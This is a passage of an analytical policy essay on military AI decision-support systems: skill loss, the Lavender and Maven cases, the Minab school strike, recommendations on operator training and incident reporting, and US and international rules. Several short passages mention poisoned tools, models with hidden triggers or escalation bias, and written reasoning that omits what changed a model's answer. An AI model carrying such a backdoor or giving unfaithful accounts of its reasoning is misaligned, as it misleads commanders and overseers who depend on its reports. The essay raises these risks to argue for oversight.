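Better data on lost skill come from medicine. In a 2025 study of four Polish centres, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the centres introduced an AI aid. The doctors found a type of precancerous growth in 28.4% of the colonoscopies before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so other changes in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. Still, the doctors were experienced specialists, and the decline appeared within months. If intelligence analysts lose skill in a similar way, they will catch a smaller share of the software's errors even if the software doesn't change.

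Pentagon leaders have worried about a different kind of dependence. According to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, feared in March that users would come to depend on a single untrustworthy tool, perhaps one that a rogue developer had poisoned. Adding a second supplier would reduce that risk but would not help an analyst who has forgotten how to read an image.

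### From Lavender to a Navy gun

Organisations decide how much time and how many people to assign to each check. Both texts warn that when a tool saves labour, leaders are tempted to demand "more with less". Both also say that speed should depend on the risk and the quality of the tools.

The 2024 paper uses two Israeli systems as examples: Gospel, which suggests buildings and other sites as targets, and Lavender, which helps to identify suspected militants. Probasco and colleagues cite an investigation by the magazine *+972* and write that the military used such software with extensive oversight before October 2023, but that policy then changed. They quote an Israeli officer: "We didn't go through them one by one". In the original article, the officer was describing how people already marked as targets were entered into software that reported when they were at home. Other testimony in the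 article supports the paper's point more directly. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mostly to confirm that the target was male. *+972* relied on unnamed officers, and the Israeli military disputes its account.

The 2025 brief no longer uses this case in its argument. Gospel and Lavender appear only in the appendix, which repeats the Israeli military's descriptions of Gospel as suggesting that an analyst focus on certain objects and of Lavender as a "general-purpose database". The notes cite *+972*, Human Rights Watch and the *Washington Post*, but a commander who reads only the text will not learn that anyone has accused the military of rubber-stamping the systems' output.

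Probasco and colleagues replace Lavender with the US Navy's Close-in Weapon System, a gun that defends ships at short range. It can fire autonomously, but crews enable that mode only under strict conditions and a well-known protocol. The gun is a good model of a rule but a poor substitute for Lavender, because it shows a control that has held, and the warning was about controls that give way under pressure. In autonomous mode it also falls outside the paper's definition of decision support, since no human uses its output to decide. The gun has one narrow task, so the Navy can write down in advance when to switch it on. A headquarters that uses Maven for thousands of different targets would find that much harder.

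### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The school stood beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces.

Some facts do not depend on unnamed officials. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base as one compound, while images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reported that the school had been online for years, and also reported evidence that at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile had hit the cluster of buildings. Human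 Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the weapons were accurate, guided ones that had not simply gone astray. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe that it was a war crime.

The US government has not accepted blame for the Iran school strike. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, quote President Trump in June: "I don't think it was us". Their agency, Reuters, had reported in March that an initial military inquiry found US forces likely responsible.

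Counts of the dead differ. The UN mission reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 killed and at least 95 wounded. A separate UN communication cited information that at least 168 had died. Iranian officials have said that more than 175 children and teachers were killed, while Iranian state media reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 in all.

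The explanation of how the Minab strike happened comes almost entirely from unnamed officials. Sources told several news organisations that the target records were out of date. The New Arab reported that three sources had told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officers bypassed them for "expediency". One source said that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but that the finding never reached the database. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg's sources said that no civilian-harm specialist had assessed the site. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and changes to the civilian-harm team's role.

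AI's role is disputed. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former officers and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. They said the compound had probably been on a list the US had built up over decades, and that AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because even an internet search turned up the school.

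In September, Bloomberg reported that the site was among those Maven had recommended for attack on the first day, and that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had trusted its recommendations too much. Work on target lists had taken minutes instead of the hours it once took. Bloomberg did not report that software ordered the strike, and David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes a human made the final decision.

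The two accounts agree that the error began with an old record kept by people. They differ on what happened next, and Bloomberg's account of that is better supported. Its sources took part in the internal review, whereas much of the Semafor article infers what happened at Minab from how the military usually selects such targets. Neither account establishes whether the "recommendation" came from a trained model or from ordinary software sorting a list. Claude's role is also unclear. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise targets, roughly 1,000 in the first 24 hours.

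If CNN and Bloomberg are both right, the same command trusted the software's recommendations and ignored its warnings. Haste can explain both, since each saves time, but automation bias alone cannot.

The official inquiry could settle much of this, but as of early December the Pentagon had not released its report. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* says the findings reached Central Command in April. It also cites a CNN report that the command had restricted access to interviews that might have helped officers still planning strikes. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections.

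On the reported facts, the authors' questions would have raised each failure, though not always through their headline wording.

| Reported failure | Question that would have raised it |
|---|---|
| The database still listed the school as an IRGC site | Data: how often does anyone update the records? |
| A separate tool's finding never reached the database | Data: which sources feed the system, and which do not? |
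| Officers bypassed warnings to save time | Human-machine interaction: does pressure for speed defeat the checks? |
| No civilian-harm specialist assessed the site | Human-machine interaction: which staff does a safe decision still require? |
| Staff placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations | Scope: has anyone tested whether Maven notices an outdated target? Human-machine interaction: do operators check for themselves? |

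The main data question in "Not Oracles of the Battlefield" is about training data and would have missed the old record. The follow-up question, about how often data are updated, directly addresses this problem. But if CNN's sources are right, the platform already displayed that question on the screen, and senior officers chose to go on without an answer.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The expansion fits Albergotti's argument that software can detect what analysts miss. But one tool had reportedly detected the change at Minab before the strike, so using more AI will help only if the findings reach the target database and officers have time to act on them.

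## The recommendations and the rules for military AI

A commander will learn of a finding like the one at Minab in time only if someone is responsible for passing it on. Probasco and colleagues end both texts with five recommendations about such responsibilities and procedures. They address people and organisations and leave technical repairs to others, because they expect future systems to have faults too.

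### Five recommendations for commanders

The first recommendation is that commanders set criteria for when, where and in what conditions a unit may use an AI-DSS, and stop using it when conditions change. The 2024 paper compares this with rules of engagement and weapons postures, which set how freely a crew may fire. The 2025 brief compares it with commanders' guidance and special instructions, and adds that troops should be ready to change the software's settings as the acceptable risk changes.

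Neither version includes a sample criterion, and the 2025 brief is hard to follow on the most difficult case. In the summary, Probasco and colleagues warn that overreliance leads to poor decisions "especially in extreme situations when risk tolerance is high". In the main text, they suggest that some systems may suit only such situations. Both can be true, because when a missile is a minute from a ship, a slow decision may do more harm than a wrong one, but the crew also has the least time to check the system's output. The criteria would have to settle in advance which concern takes priority. Central Command's tighter procedures since Minab may do so, but commanders rarely publish such orders, so outsiders can't tell.

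The second recommendation is to train and qualify operators. Armed forces already make pilots and gunners pass tests before they work unsupervised. Operators would study, then practise in safe conditions, and those whose systems support lethal decisions would sit exams. A unit commander would then qualify each operator for a particular role. It is unclear how firm the recommendation for exams is. In the summary of the 2025 brief, operators "should" take them, but in the main text the systems "could" come with them. The one example given of good practice is a course in responsible AI at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery.

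The US government has since acted on training but has not required exams. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days, until 3 October, to create an AI curriculum. The curriculum is to teach staff the limits of current AI as well as its uses.

The third recommendation is to certify whole units. "Not Oracles of the Battlefield" cites no existing practice as a model for this, but armies and navies routinely test a brigade or a ship's crew as a whole before deploying it. Leaders would confirm, frequently or even continuously, that a unit can carry out its commander's intent with the system. The unit would log how it uses the system and share the results with data scientists, test experts and analysts.

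American efforts in 2026 have mostly focused on the software alone. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, and the White House ordered standard test methods for national security AI within 120 days. Neither would measure how many of the software's errors a given headquarters catches. The Pentagon's independent test office might, but the latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

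Fourth, each unit would have a Responsible AI officer, similar to the officers who already oversee weapons safety or occupational safety. In the 2024 paper, this "AI safety officer" mainly advises operators and passes on news from central offices. In the 2025 brief, the officer also reports incidents upwards. Neither document gives the officer power to halt the use of a system or says who would protect an officer who reports a superior. These omissions matter if senior officers really did bypass warnings before the strike on Minab, because an adviser they could overrule would have changed little. Neither the White House order nor the Arms Control Association's account of Congress's plans mentions such a post.

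The fifth recommendation is to report AI incidents through a system modeled on the military's system for mishaps. The 2025 brief changes this recommendation more than the others, adding a central repository that operators and researchers can search. In both versions, Probasco and colleagues urge the military to publish at least some reports, partly because another country might mistake an AI failure for an attack. When they wrote, the Pentagon was still working out how to document such incidents.

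This is also the recommendation closest to becoming law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in its draft of the next defence bill, which was still before Congress in early December. The executive branch has shown less interest. The White House order defines "AI incident response", but the public text doesn't use the phrase anywhere else. The Pentagon has not yet released its report on Minab, the incident other units would learn the most from.

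### What the argument asks of developers

Although the recommendations leave technology aside, the analysis that leads up to them implies duties for the people who build an AI-DSS. They should:

- test it in the range of conditions where units may use it;
- tell users where it performs well and where it performs badly;
- put software guardrails on LLM tools and supply clear guidelines for their use;
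- make it visible to users when the data are skewed, for example because one sensor dominates;
- use incident reports to correct faults.

The guardrails are new in the 2025 brief. The 2024 paper recommended only limiting an LLM to a defined set of tasks. Neither text specifies who would check whether a company had followed these recommendations, or what would happen if it had not.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes Pentagon acquisition standards that would require suppliers to show that a system resists manipulation and follows its operators' intent. Suppliers might also have to provide readable and faithful records of a model's reasoning, and declare where they cannot interpret it. Faithfulness is the hardest requirement to enforce, because models' written reasoning often leaves out what changed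 the answer, as Anthropic found in tests. A contract would therefore have to specify how to measure faithfulness and how much is enough.

Guardrails have also become a political matter. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in early 2026 over the company's limits on military use of Claude. The White House has since ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The order need not conflict with the 2025 brief, which recommends limits that match what a tool has been shown to do. Commanders have good reason to want such limits too. But the order does mean that the government will have to approve the guardrails, so it needs staff who can judge which ones are useful and which get in the way.

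### Certification without a pass mark

The AI Now Institute has a more basic objection than any about a single recommendation. In *Safety Co-option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that engineers judge nuclear plants and other safety-critical systems against accepted limits on risk, and that no such limits exist for AI. Without such limits, they argue, AI companies and their allies have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones of their own. They want military AI to meet the same kind of threshold as other defence systems.

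Probasco and colleagues recommend continuous certification but never say what result a unit must achieve. Without that standard, the commander who wants the tool also decides whether it is good enough.

A pass mark would also let testers calculate how much testing a claim of safety requires. If a unit and its software choose a wrong target with probability *p*, the chance that they make no errors in *n* independent tests is (1−*p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below *p*, testers need this chance to be at most 0.05, so the unit and its software must pass roughly 3/*p* tests without an error. That means 299 tests for an error rate of 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. Across the 13,000 targets of the Iran campaign, an error rate of 1% would have meant about 130 wrong targets. A new model or a new theatre of war would require new tests, and testers can only count errors where they know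 the right answer.

Defenders of the looser approach can reply that no agreed error rate exists for war. The law of armed conflict requires feasible precautions and forbids excessive harm to civilians, and what that permits depends on the target. This is a good reason to set different thresholds for different uses. The US military's safety standard for equipment, MIL-STD-882E, already sorts hazards by severity and probability, and department policy requires greater risks to be accepted by more senior officials. A headquarters could start by requiring that a unit using the software make no more errors than experienced staff make without it on the same cases. As written, the third recommendation does not answer AI Now's objection, although the logs it calls for would provide data that could be used to set a threshold.

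### A directive about weapons

The main US policy on autonomy in war is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A weapon must also have performed reliably under realistic conditions.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this leaves out the software that now matters most. Their reasoning runs as follows:

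1. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It does not extend to software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action.
2. Such software has escaped scrutiny because policymakers presume that a human who makes the final decision is exercising judgement.
3. In practice the software has already shaped the decision by choosing what the human sees, at a speed that makes independent checks difficult.
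4. Stale data, sabotage or a flaw in the model can therefore lead to a wrongful strike even though a human remains formally in charge.
5. The Pentagon should therefore extend the directive to AI-DSS.

The first premise needs a qualification. The directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that find possible targets, point them out to an operator and rank them. The directive can therefore cover these functions when they are part of a weapon but not when they run on Maven at a headquarters. This makes the gap look more arbitrary than "Not Oracles of the Battlefield" suggests.

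The third premise has good support from the experiments on automation bias and, if the reporting is right, from Minab. Support for the fourth is uneven. Stale data reportedly played a part at Minab, but the evidence for more exotic dangers, such as models with hidden triggers or a bias towards escalation, comes from experiments. "Not Oracles of the Battlefield" acknowledges this and says only that such failures could plausibly occur in operations.

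Even a reader who accepts all four premises might prefer a separate policy to a longer directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further by treating the whole AI-enabled kill chain, from sensor feeds to the choice of target, as a weapon system. But Maven also handles budgets and supplies, and few people would call those functions weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways avoid this problem by defining most of the duties they propose by function. They want one named person in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force, and they want lawyers to review AI-DSS as a "means or method of warfare".

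The paper's most demanding proposal is that people carefully review every AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle. The Iran campaign averaged about 340 targets a day. If each target needed a 20-minute review at three stages, that would take about 340 hours of work a day, or 43 people on eight-hour shifts. The reviews would use up some of the labour that Maven saves, but they would still require far fewer people than the earlier cell of 2,000.

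In June the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, described the work as still under way in late July. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Tan wanted the new text to specify how to classify AI agents that propose courses of action, which the definitions at the time did not make clear.

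### Speed and binding limits

US policy since January 2026 has favoured adopting AI quickly. That month Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued a memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, that aimed to make the military an "AI-first" force. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and created a board that can waive internal requirements. He also told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He considers the risk of moving too slowly greater than the risk of imperfectly aligned systems.

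There is a serious argument for adopting military AI quickly, because delay also harms people, including soldiers who fight with poorer information and civilians near a target that better software would have ruled out. The White House argues that AI can make operations more precise, that earlier rules slowed adoption and that rivals are deploying AI with little regard for human oversight. Maven's history gives the case for speed some support, since the 18th Airborne Corps could not have improved the software by waiting for a finished product. Competition also matters to many in Washington. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes the view that the US may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

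The argument for speed is stronger for getting tools to units early than for hurrying the decisions made with them. A unit can receive a model within 30 days and still spend 20 minutes on each target. Hegseth's memorandum does not separate the two, because a board that waives requirements to get tools adopted may also waive the tests that safe decisions depend on.

Advocates of binding limits object that the present ones are vague and easy to waive or rescind. The Pentagon has never defined "appropriate levels of human judgment". Tan cites a 2016 US statement that the phrase is deliberately vague because the right level depends on the setting. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* adds that senior officials can waive the directive's special review of autonomous weapons in cases of "urgent military need". A president can also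 replace policy by order, as Trump did in June when he rescinded the previous national security memorandum on AI. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. A law would be harder to undo, so the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for limits in the defence bill.

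The case has weaknesses too. A statute can repeat a vague phrase just as a directive can, and a rule precise enough to enforce may work for drones but not for planning tools. Such a rule would also restrain only the countries that obey it.

The Senate committee's draft tries to satisfy both camps. It urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, but it also requires ways for people to intervene and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, trace part of this to Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator. The draft's only flat prohibition is on using AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee did not adopt a proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, where decision support would be used.

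Records and an incident repository would slow a commander very little, so the need for speed is not a strong reason to oppose them. But they depend on the government's willingness to share information, which is declining. After Trump ordered agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" in official language, the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office. The renaming changed no regulations, and Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said that its programmes would continue without interruption. But Vincent found that the office's redesigned website named only Stanley and a deputy, and Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs Maven. An officer with an incident to report can presumably find out, but outside researchers and the office's suppliers may not be able to.

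### Positions outside Washington

Other governments' standards are no more exact than the American one. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the American wording alongside Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and none of the three specifies what is appropriate.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the law of war, is more specific about weapons than about decision support. Since 2021 it has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. On decision support, it holds that software may inform the judgements the law requires, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, but that a person must make them. That fits with the advice of Probasco and colleagues, but both leave open how anyone would know whether the person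 had made the judgement or simply accepted the software's output.

United Nations talks have followed a similar pattern. Experts have discussed autonomous weapons there for over a decade, and the UN wanted a binding instrument by 2026. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft, but Tan wrote in July 2026 that the main goals remained unmet, partly because governments disagree about definitions. Even a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover Maven. In 2024, the General Assembly opened a separate discussion of military AI that extends beyond weapons, but so far it has led only to reports and informal talks.

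The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) also cover decision support, but produce only voluntary commitments. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, states considered a declaration that, much like the 2025 brief, called for human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and training. The United States and China did not sign it, but Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present did.

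Those two governments have since used similar language with each other. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China said in its account of the meeting that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to Voice of America, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Both armed forces could honour it without changing how they use decision support, because an AI-DSS by definition leaves the decision to a human.
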